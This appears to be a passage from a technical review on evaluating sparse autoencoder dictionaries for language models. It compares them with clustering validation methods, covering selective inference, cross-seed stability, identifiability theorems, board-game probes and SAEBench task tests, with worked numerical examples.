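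Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that evaluating a clustering algorithm requires knowing why the user wants clusters and how they will be used. They would rather have a catalog of clustering problems, with evaluation methods suited to each, than a search for the best algorithm overall. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, similarly argues that truth in cluster analysis depends on context and aims, and asks researchers to state which idea of a true cluster they are using. Once the purpose is chosen, some groupings can still be better than others. A delivery company, for example, can compare groupings by measuring driving times.

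### Internal indices compared with expert labels

When labels exist, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well a clustering matches them. It counts the pairs of items that are together in both groupings, then corrects for chance:

ARI = (shared pairs − expected) / (maximum − expected)

The maximum is the average of two counts, the number of pairs that each grouping puts together. The expected number is the product of those counts divided by the number of all pairs. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average.

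Suppose experts label three articles as law and three as music, and an algorithm puts one law article with the music. The experts' grouping puts six pairs of articles together, the algorithm's puts seven together, and four of those pairs are the same. There are 15 pairs in all, so the groupings would share 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 pairs on average by chance. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts 2.8 from both the actual number of shared pairs, 4, and the maximum used in the formula, 6.5, which is the average of 6 and 7. The ARI is therefore 1.2/3.7, or 0.32. Without the correction for chance, the score is much higher, at 67%, because the two groupings agree on whether to put the articles together for 10 of the 15 pairs.

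Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022) tested 52 internal indices on 62 data sets with expert labels in *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* Given the correct number of clusters, they searched for the grouping that maximized each index and used the ARI to compare it with the experts' grouping. The search started from dozens of candidates, including the experts' grouping, so if it ended elsewhere, the result had a higher index value than the experts' grouping. A failed search therefore can't explain the disagreement.

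The table shows some of the results, along with those of two clustering algorithms.

| Index or algorithm | What it favors | Mean ARI | Median ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies–Bouldin | Compact clusters with distant centers | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Silhouette | Items closer to their own cluster than to the next | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Caliński–Harabasz | Small squared distances to cluster centers | 0.49 | 0.48 |
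| Dunn | A wide gap between clusters relative to their width | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Near-neighbor share | Items in the same cluster as their 25 nearest neighbors | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| K-means (algorithm) | The same as Caliński–Harabasz | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Genie (algorithm) | Chains of close neighbors, without very unequal cluster sizes | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Maximizing the silhouette gave groupings that scored less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A version that weights each cluster equally did even worse, with a mean of 0.15, because it tended to produce one huge cluster and several tiny ones. Indices based on near neighbors did better because they can follow clusters of any shape.

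Many of the data sets are artificial, with shapes such as rings and spirals, which puts indices that favor round clusters at a disadvantage. Gagolewski and colleagues also developed Genie. The ranking might differ for other data or for choosing the number of clusters, which they did not test. *Clustering strategy and method selection* also warns that known categories, such as those in expert labels, may not be the only real ones and may not match any pattern in the data. Gagolewski and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting any of several expert groupings for 13 of the data sets.

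### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

Researchers often follow clustering with a significance test. Biologists, for example, group cells by gene activity and then test whether the groups differ. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups' true averages were equal. But the calculation assumes the researchers chose the groups before seeing the data.

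If you draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and split them at the median, the lower half averages about −0.8 and the upper half about 0.8. For two groups of 50 chosen in advance, the difference between averages would have a standard error of 0.2. The difference here is 1.6, eight times that, so a test that ignores how the groups were chosen gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵, even though all the numbers came from one distribution and the split itself guaranteed the difference.

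*Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) shows that testing the clusters on a second sample doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher must first assign each new item to a cluster using the same measurements that are then tested. If new numbers below 0 go to the lower group and the rest to the upper group, the averages will again differ by about 1.6.

Their solution, called selective inference, calculates how often the averages would be at least this far apart if the true averages were equal, considering only data sets that would have produced these two clusters. To make this calculable, they keep the shape of each cluster fixed and slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centers. They find the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters, and compare the observed distance only with those.

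Suppose the centers are 4 apart, and the algorithm returns the clusters only at distances of 3.8 or more. Suppose also that chance produces a distance of at least 4 with probability 0.001, which is the ordinary p-value, and at least 3.8 with probability 0.002. The selective p-value is 0.001/0.002, or 0.5, because about half of the chance results that produce these clusters have centers at least 4 apart.

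Gao and colleagues tried both tests on measurements of penguins and on blood cells whose types were already known:

| Clusters compared | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of one penguin species | 0.004 | 0.59 |
| Three pairs of clusters, all memory T cells | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70 |
| Three pairs of clusters, matching three cell types | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | All below 10⁻²⁷ |

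The selective test distinguished the real divisions from the artificial ones in the cell data. It was less successful with the penguin data, where its p-values for three pairs of clusters containing different species were 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71. The test has little power to detect a real difference when the observed distance between clusters is close to the smallest distance that would produce those clusters.

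The original test also requires normally distributed data with known variability. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extended it to k-means. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) removed the need to know the measurements' variances and correlations. In that paper's simulations, the ordinary test wrongly found a difference in 85% to 100% of cases. The replacement tests a stricter hypothesis, that every item in the two clusters has the same true average.

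A selective p-value can be small even when the data doesn't contain two separate groups. If the items' true averages increase gradually from one end of the data to the other, the two halves have different true averages, but there is no gap between them.

### Describing and scoring a latent on the same passages

Autointerpretability scores can be circular in the same way. If the scorer tests a description on the passages the explainer read, the same data serve both to form the hypothesis and to test it. Gao and colleagues write about cells and penguins, so applying their argument to latents is an inference, but the parallel is close.

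Suppose a latent is active at random, and an explainer considers 200 unrelated traits that each occur in 20% of passages. The chance that at least six of ten activating passages have a given trait is 0.6%, but the chance that this happens for at least one of the 200 traits is 72%. The explainer will therefore usually find a description that fits at least 60% of the passages it has read but only about 20% of new ones.

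New passages solve this problem, although new items did not solve the one in clustering. The latent's activity determines which passages count as activating, and the scorer judges whether the text fits the description. Because the description played no part in choosing those passages, a good match is evidence for it. That evidence is weaker if a researcher scores several descriptions on the new passages and reports only the best score. The best description should then be scored again on a third set of passages, as should a latent chosen because it ranked first among thousands.

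Using new passages doesn't help if the comparison uses the activations themselves. An encoder selects passages whose activation vectors lie far along a direction, so they will differ from the rest along that direction whatever it represents. A random direction would pass the same test. A researcher who groups documents with an autoencoder's latents and then tests which latents differ between the groups faces the original clustering problem. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) develops a selective test for one feature at a time, which fits this case more closely. However, the test assumes normally distributed data, and latents are far from normal because they are zero on most inputs.

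### What carries over to sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder can use many latents on one item, so there is no partition to score. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' GPT-2 autoencoder, 65 latents were active on an average token. Assigning each token to its most active latent would make it possible to calculate the silhouette but would discard the other 64. The ARI depends on whether two tokens belong together, but they might share three active latents and differ in the other 62. Fuzzy clustering allows partial membership, but in its standard form an item's memberships must sum to one, like the weights in a topic model.

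Kleinberg's theorem doesn't apply directly either, because it concerns methods that turn distances into partitions. If the true directions outnumber the dimensions, some must overlap, so a score that always rewards greater separation could penalize the true dictionary.

Evaluators can instead consider one latent at a time and compare the passages that activate it with those that don't. Paulo and Belrose's example embedding scoring does this much like the silhouette, except that the inactive passages are a mixture of everything else rather than a cluster. As with the evenly spread line, if a latent's activity varies smoothly, cutting it at any threshold gives two groups that differ on average, so a good separation score doesn't show that the latent represents an on/off feature.

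Clustering statistics apply more directly to the latents themselves. Sorting decoder directions into families, such as the narrower latents from feature splitting, produces a partition with a silhouette or gap statistic that can be calculated. But the directions have hundreds of dimensions, so a low silhouette may again mean little.

The gap statistic's comparison with structureless data does not require a partition, so it can also be applied to dictionaries. An evaluator can train one dictionary on the real activations and another on structureless data, then check whether the first scores higher. The choice of reference data matters here too. Shuffling each dimension of the activations separately destroys the correlations between dimensions, so a dictionary that beats this reference may have learned only those correlations, as with the points on the diagonal. Artificial activations with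 the same correlations would be a stricter reference.

A dictionary's value depends on its purpose, as a clustering's does, but a dictionary meant to explain a network should also describe features the network actually uses. Researchers can test whether the network uses a direction by changing the activations along it, whereas changing a cluster label has no effect on the objects being clustered.

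## Stability across training runs and samples

Autoencoder training starts from random weights unrelated to the network under study. If a different random start produces different latents, at most one of the two dictionaries can be the network's one true set of features. Training twice is enough to check whether the latents differ, without labels, judges or planted features.

The argument is weaker for individual latents. If a network has more features than either dictionary can hold, each run could find a different subset of them, and a latent that appears in only one run could still be real. Researchers therefore measure how much two dictionaries overlap and which latents appear in both.

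### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. To pair them, researchers calculate the cosine similarity between every latent in one dictionary and every latent in the other, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The score is either the average similarity of the pairs or the share of pairs above a threshold, often 0.7.

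Suppose two runs have two latents each, with these similarities:

| | P (run 2) | Q (run 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A (run 1) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B (run 1) | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A simpler rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbor. In this example, A and B would both match P and pass the threshold, even though nothing in run 1 is close to Q. The Hungarian algorithm can use P only once. It pairs B with P and A with Q because their similarities add up to 1.1 (0.8 + 0.3), while pairing A with P and B with Q would give 1.0 (0.9 + 0.1). Only the match between B and P passes the threshold, so half of the latents pass.

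Every latent is matched to another, even if the two are not very similar, so the scores should be compared with those expected by chance. The highest cosine similarity between a given direction and N random ones in d dimensions is on average no more than about √(2 ln N / d). For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, this bound is 0.16, so a match above 0.7 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But activations may vary mainly along far fewer dimensions, in which case the directions in both dictionaries will lie mostly along those. With 100 dimensions, the bound rises to 0.44.

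### Older uses in clustering and signal separation

In 2002, Asa Ben-Hur, André Elisseeff and Isabelle Guyon proposed choosing the number of clusters by stability. Their method draws many pairs of overlapping subsamples, clusters each subsample, and checks whether the items shared by each pair are grouped the same way in both. Tilman Lange and colleagues later split the data into separate halves, clustered each half, trained a classifier on the first half's clusters, and measured how often its predictions for the second half disagreed with the clusters found there. Because agreement is more likely by chance when there are fewer clusters, they compared this disagreement with that of random labels.

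Independent component analysis separates mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. Its results can also depend on the random start. Johan Himberg and Aapo Hyvärinen's Icasso software runs the analysis many times, with new starting points or resampled data, and groups similar components from different runs. Components that appear in nearly every run form tight groups.

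In 2006, Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál studied the stability of clustering when the sample is large and the algorithm always finds the best grouping. The result is stable if one grouping is better than all others, and unstable if a symmetry in the data makes several equally good. Neither outcome depends on whether the clusters are real. Suppose three equally large, tight groups lie at 0, 10 and 20, and k-means must make two clusters. Merging the left pair is as good as merging the right pair, so the answer changes from sample to sample. If the third group moves to 21, merging the left pair is always better, so the result is stable. It is still wrong, because there are three groups.

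Von Luxburg's 2010 overview of clustering stability notes that, in practice, k-means often stops at a suboptimal grouping. With too many clusters, different starts tend to split different groups, so instability can be a sign that the number is too high. Autoencoders are similar because their training can also stop at different solutions.

Consensus clustering, a popular method in genetics, clusters many subsamples of the data and records how often each pair of items lands in the same cluster. Yasin Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues found in 2014 that it divides random data with no clusters into apparently stable groups. They recommended comparing the results with those from artificial data that has the same correlations between genes but no clusters, much like the reference data for the gap statistic.

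### Retraining with a different random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. They matched the latents twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, the dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents from the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

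Further runs found some of the missing latents, but with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. That share was falling slowly as seeds were added, and the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero, so some latents might remain unique however many dictionaries the researchers trained. Overlap fell with dictionary size and with the number of latents that could be active at once, and rose with longer training.

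Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. Latents shared by more seeds had higher detection scores on average, but one unmatched latent, for definite articles and other common words in legal text, scored 0.91. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.27 and was described as a latent for punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for the contrast between the two scores, so it isn't typical, but a single run can evidently miss interpretable latents. They regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the model's features.

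### Higher consistency for some designs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such low overlap is avoidable. They score two dictionaries by the average similarity of matched decoder directions, ignoring sign. The table shows their results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents from Pythia-160M and 65,536 latents from Gemma-2-2B.

| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
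| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (ReLU with an L1 penalty) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These are best-case results, because the researchers tried several sparsity settings for each design and reported the most consistent one. JumpReLU's rise from near the bottom to about second place suggests the ranking depends on the model and the training settings.

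Latents that fired more often were more consistent. In the TopK dictionaries for Pythia, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest group, active no more than about twice per million tokens, to 0.96 for the most frequent group, active at least 26,700 times per million. Matched latents with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with a directional similarity below 0.11 averaged 1.7, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3.

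### Changing the size of the dictionary or the sample

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2. They counted a latent as matched if its nearest neighbor in another dictionary had a decoder similarity above 0.7. Between dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a match. But of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no match in the smallest. One of these was active on "make sure", and its nearest neighbors had similarities of only about 0.3. Adding the unmatched latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they captured information that it lacked.

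Other latents in a larger dictionary represent much the same information in a different way. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can represent each color and shape separately, so a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Sparsity favors the nine combinations even if color and shape are independent.

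Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The parts resembled latents from a smaller dictionary of 3,072 latents, but they explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A latent that disappears when the dictionary grows may therefore have been replaced by narrower or combined versions of itself.

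Stability also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on smaller samples with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's rule.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
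| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was nearly as good as the reference's, but most latents had no close match. The encoder and decoder matchings often gave a latent the same partner even when the match was not close. In one such pair, one latent responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

The runs probably started from the same random weights, which may have increased the overlap. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries (1,507, for example), which would almost never happen with different starting weights. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem with Google's public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which all used the same seed.

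It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the additional data. According to the paper, training used a fixed number of steps, but it also used each activation only once, in batches of constant size. If the second description is right, smaller samples would have meant fewer steps, so longer training could explain some of the gain.

### Why the studies disagree

Paulo and Belrose found standard autoencoders with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. Different settings may explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues' most consistent TopK dictionary for Pythia had only 20 latents active at a time, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs falls as this number rises. Song and colleagues' standard dictionary also had many latents that almost never fired, which lowered its average consistency.

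The measures also differ, and two sets of pairs with almost the same average similarity can have very different shares above a threshold. If half of the pairs have a similarity of 1 and half have 0.4, the average is 0.70 and 50% of the pairs are above 0.7. If every pair has a similarity of 0.69, none are. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match. Song and colleagues ignore the sign of the similarity, so they count a direction and its exact opposite as a perfect match. In most designs, however, a latent can't have negative activity, so the two would represent different things.

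The measure is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since 83% of Song and colleagues' matched TopK latents had a decoder similarity above 0.58. Training length doesn't explain it either, because Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases overlap, and they used 8 billion tokens while Song and colleagues used only 500 million. Nearest-neighbor matching, which Leask and colleagues used, also seems to matter little, because it gave Paulo and Belrose nearly the same share as the Hungarian algorithm. Other possible explanations include dictionary size, the number of active latents, and the part of the network that supplied the activations, all of which differed between the two studies.

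A similarity threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma, because above roughly those similarities, adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one stopped helping the smaller one.

### Stable directions with unstable activations

Two runs can learn nearly the same directions but activate them differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports an average direction similarity of 0.81 between runs for TopK dictionaries of 4,096 latents from Pythia-160M. But once latents were matched across runs, those active in both made up only 40% of those active in either. Each run had 40 active latents per input, so typically about 23 were the same.

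Two runs can learn identical dictionaries and still use different latents for the same activation. Suppose both learn the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and two latents may be active at once. The activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, and it is also the third direction plus the fourth. One run might use the first two latents and the other the last two, and both would reconstruct the activation perfectly. A description of when a latent fires could then be right for one run and wrong for the other.

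Letting latents have negative activations raised the overlap of active latents from 40% to 63%, and the similarity of their directions from 0.81 to 0.87. A more powerful encoder that computes its activations in several steps made both the active latents and their directions almost perfectly stable on artificial data. But better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better stability. On Pythia, the same encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but an overlap of only 38%.

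### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity can make a dictionary unique even when it has more directions than dimensions. Song and colleagues use a theorem by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer, which has three main conditions:

- Every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k directions.
- Two different combinations of up to k latents never give the same vector.
- The data include enough different combinations.

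Any two dictionaries that fit such data perfectly are then the same, apart from the order and scale of their directions.

The second condition requires every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent. The four directions in the example violate it because they all lie in one plane, but in 768 dimensions it is easy to satisfy for small k. The data requirement is much harder to meet. In the version of the theorem that Song and colleagues use, the number of examples required is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. For 16,384 latents and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

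Real reconstructions also have errors, so different combinations of features must give clearly different vectors. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* therefore requires the directions active on any two inputs to be close to perpendicular as a group. If features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, both the directions and the activations become nearly unique as the error approaches zero. While later preparing the proof for the proof-checking language Lean, the researchers found that one of their assumptions about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

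The "animal" and "dog" features from the absorption example violate the variety condition. The theorem requires pairs of inputs whose only common feature is "dog", but any two inputs with "dog" also share "animal". Many concepts in language are nested this way.

Even if a unique best dictionary exists, training may not find it. In Korznikov and colleagues' uniform test, three of the four designs failed, although few enough features were active at a time for the solution to be unique in principle.

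Two training runs can also disagree when both nearly recover the true features. Song and colleagues planted 80 features and trained dictionaries with 160 latents. The average similarity was 0.95 between planted features and latents but only 0.77 between runs, because each feature had several good matches and different runs learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 features in 20 dimensions, the average similarity was 0.74 between planted features and latents and 0.62 between runs. The 0.74 is weak evidence of recovery, because in 20 dimensions a latent's best match among 800 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.67.

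In other cases, the runs recover the same group of features but not the same individual directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a test with 100 planted features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs found similar planes but different directions within them. For such latents, the plane may be a better unit to interpret than any one direction.

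### Stability as a guide to interpretable latents

Jedryszek and Crook tested whether stability could help find interpretable latents in the protein model Boltz-1. For each of the 141 latents in their intrusion test, they measured stability as the latent's average similarity to its matches in two other runs. Of the 17 latents with a stability of at least 0.5, nine (53%) passed the intrusion test, compared with eight (6%) of the other 124. Stability therefore helped predict which latents would pass, but discarding every latent below 0.5 would have removed almost half of those that passed.

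Jedryszek and Crook report that they chose these latents after an earlier sampling design found no effect, so the result may be weaker for other latents.

A simpler rule, selecting latents active mostly on one kind of amino acid, did better on the same set. It found 14 of the 17 passing latents with 25 tests and required no extra training runs. The researchers thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it also needs testing on new data.

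Stability may partly reflect the kind of concept a latent represents. In a broader analysis of 21 layers, the latents that best identified particular amino acids recurred in both other runs 56% of the time, compared with 15% for those that best matched known functional sites. Across all concepts, stability correlated at 0.51 with how well a latent identified its concept, but among concepts of the same type the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19.

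The stability cutoff would have rejected all four latents for zinc-binding sites, as well as one for a histidine in a short sequence found in many enzymes. The histidine latent was active on nine of the 23 copies of that sequence in the data, and on no other histidine in the proteins containing the sequence. Jedryszek and Crook checked whether these five latents belonged to a group of directions that the runs shared, as in the planted plane. They found no evidence of this, though five latents are too few to rule it out.

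### Guarantees that a feature will return

Tajfar and Tajfar developed certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that a recovered feature will still count as recovered after a given change to the dictionary. Suppose a planted feature counts as recovered when a latent lies within 30° of it, and the nearest latent is 20° away. The feature will still count as recovered if that latent moves by less than 10°, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.985 between its old and new directions.

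The certificates were correct in every test, but they gave no useful guarantee for any feature across separate runs, or even between two checkpoints of one run, because the directions moved too far. An average similarity of 0.8, which is high by the standards of the studies above, corresponds to an angle of 37°. These tests used small artificial dictionaries, so certificates for language models remain untested.

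### Why instability is the stronger evidence

A wrong latent can appear in every run. Training probably favors absorption whatever the seed, so two successful runs would both produce an "animal" latent that doesn't activate on dogs. Ben-David and colleagues identified the same problem in clustering.

If a latent disappears when only the seed changes, and the new dictionary reconstructs the activations equally well, good reconstruction doesn't require that latent. The latent may still describe something real, as the zinc latents apparently do, but the claim that it is one of the network's own units needs other evidence, such as a test of whether the network uses it. Instability is therefore stronger evidence against that claim than stability is for it.

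## Tests with known concepts and practical tasks

Nobody can list every feature of a language model, but researchers can label texts as French or English, or as written by a nurse or a professor. They can then check whether a dictionary represents those concepts, and whether changing its latents changes how the model uses the concepts. Like ProxAnn's tests of topic models, many of these checks score a dictionary by using it in a practical task.

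### Board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, chose networks for which they could compute many likely features. One small language model was trained on 16 million chess games and another on 20 million Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, but earlier studies had found that their activations encode the positions of the pieces. A program can compute the true board from the moves and check a statement such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such statements, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece.

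The first of their two scores, coverage, finds the latent that best predicts each statement and averages the results:

coverage = average over statements of (highest F1 of any latent)

The second, board reconstruction, combines latents. For each statement, the researchers use 1,000 games to list the latents that are at least 95% precise. In 1,000 other games, they predict that a statement is true whenever any latent on its list is active, and calculate the F1 score of the predicted board.

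Suppose four latents each fire only when a knight is on f3, and each fires on a different quarter of those positions. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4, and the statement "a knight is on f3" contributes a score of only 0.4 to the coverage average. Together, the four latents identify the knight every time, so board reconstruction is perfect for this statement.

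The table shows the best results from more than 500 autoencoders per game, next to those of linear probes trained on the true boards.

| Game and score | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

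The autoencoders captured most of the board but had a good single latent for far fewer statements, as in the knight example. The probes show that the information the autoencoders missed was present in the activations. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096 on both coverage and reconstruction, although the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures, L0 and loss recovered.

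### A supervised dictionary for one task

A narrow language task can come close to providing the known concepts that a board game does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

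They built a supervised dictionary by averaging activations. The entry for "Mary is the answer" is the average activation over all sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. Each activation is approximately the overall average plus three entries, one per attribute. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, a researcher subtracts Mary's entry and adds Anna's.

This dictionary provides a standard for three tests of an autoencoder:

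- **Approximation:** replace the activations with reconstructions and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right name. Then do the reverse, removing the reconstruction and keeping what it missed, which should ruin the model's performance.
- **Control:** take two sentences that differ in one attribute, and swap a few latents to bring the first activation as close as possible to the second. The edit succeeds if the model gives the same answer as it does when the researchers insert the second activation itself.
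- **Interpretability:** calculate how well each latent's activity matches an attribute or a simple combination of attributes, such as a group of names. Then check whether removing the well-matched latents damages performance.

The control test doesn't require the latents to have any particular meaning, so a dictionary that divides the task differently can still pass. With the supervised dictionary, replacing a single entry matched the correct answer more than 80% of the time. Autoencoders trained only on these sentences could change the order of the names, and to a small extent the answer, but needed more latents. Those trained on general web text often needed 32 or more to have a noticeable effect, and did no better than autoencoders trained on the task with decoder directions fixed at random values. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders exhaustively, so better training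 might narrow the gap.

Even the task-specific autoencoders mostly missed a concept that the model used. At one point in the network, both names affected the answer about equally, but the autoencoders learned few latents for the repeated name and more for the name that appears once. The directions for the name that appears once were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the autoencoders learned more latents for the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. It suggests that an autoencoder can fail to capture an important concept because another concept's directions are slightly longer.

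### The task tests in SAEBench

SAEBench, a test suite by Karvonen and colleagues, extends this approach to many concepts. It includes five tests based on labeled data or practical tasks, along with measures of reconstruction and feature absorption and an autointerpretability score.

| Test | What the researcher supplies | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Texts labeled by language, profession, topic and so on | Accuracy of a classifier that sees only a few latents |
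| RAVEL | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates | Whether changing latents alters one attribute and leaves others alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Texts with two labels, such as profession and gender | How much of a classifier's bias disappears after setting some latents to zero |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Texts in several classes | Whether removing one class's latents harms only that class's classifier |
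| Unlearning | Texts and questions about hazardous biology, and unrelated ones | How far accuracy on the biology questions falls without harm elsewhere |

Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, it picks the latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative texts, trains a classifier on them, and measures the classifier's accuracy on new texts. A high score with one latent means that this latent is nearly dedicated to the concept.

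RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, it copies the values of some latents, chosen by an automated search, from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should change the model's answer for the country to Japan but leave its answer for the language as French. The score is the average of the success rate for the intended change and the rate at which other attributes stay the same, so rates of 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.75. A supervised method scored 0.87, which indicates what is achievable.

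SCR starts with a classifier trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender instead of profession. The test sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures accuracy on a balanced set:

SCR = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, the score is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. TPP trains one classifier per class. If removing the latents for accountants lowers the accuracy of the accountant classifier by 25 percentage points and that of the other classifiers by an average of 5, the score for that class is 0.20.

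The unlearning test selects latents that activate often on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to negative values whenever they activate. The score is the lowest accuracy on biology questions among settings that keep more than 99% accuracy on unrelated questions the model could already answer. Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for only one of the available unlearning tests, so the score covers only biology.

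Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve the other scores. Standard ReLU autoencoders had the worst reconstruction, but at an L0 above 200 they did best at sparse probing with one latent. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and autointerpretability but worsened SCR and absorption for most designs. Matryoshka autoencoders were the main exception, possibly because their nested groups preserve general concepts that other designs split up. The best sparsity also depended on the test, and for RAVEL and TPP it was an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise against combining the results into a single score.

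### Checks on the tests themselves

Chanin later found serious problems with two of these tests, TPP and SCR. With 50 latents removed, repeating TPP on the same autoencoder with a new random seed changed the score so much that two dictionaries would have to differ by 0.083 for the gap to be reliable, when the average score was only 0.094. With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR scores fell as training continued, so less-trained dictionaries scored higher.

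On artificial activations, scores from sparse probing with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well an autoencoder recovered the planted directions. For TPP with ten latents, the correlation was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with ten latents and −0.64 with 500. Even with ten latents, a dictionary made of the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Chanin recommends against using either TPP or SCR.

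Sparse probing can identify a poor dictionary but can't rank good ones. With 16 latents, almost all trained autoencoders scored above 0.99 at detecting single planted features, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka autoencoders did best, so the case for that design is weaker than it first appeared. The broader finding about reconstruction doesn't depend on SCR or TPP, because the ReLU result comes from sparse probing. RAVEL's overall score was highly repeatable, but Chanin could not check its validity because RAVEL requires a real language model.

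### Probing under difficult conditions

SAEBench mostly compares dictionaries with each other. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries improve on ordinary methods. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or a sentence is grammatical. They trained classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations and on autoencoder latents, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

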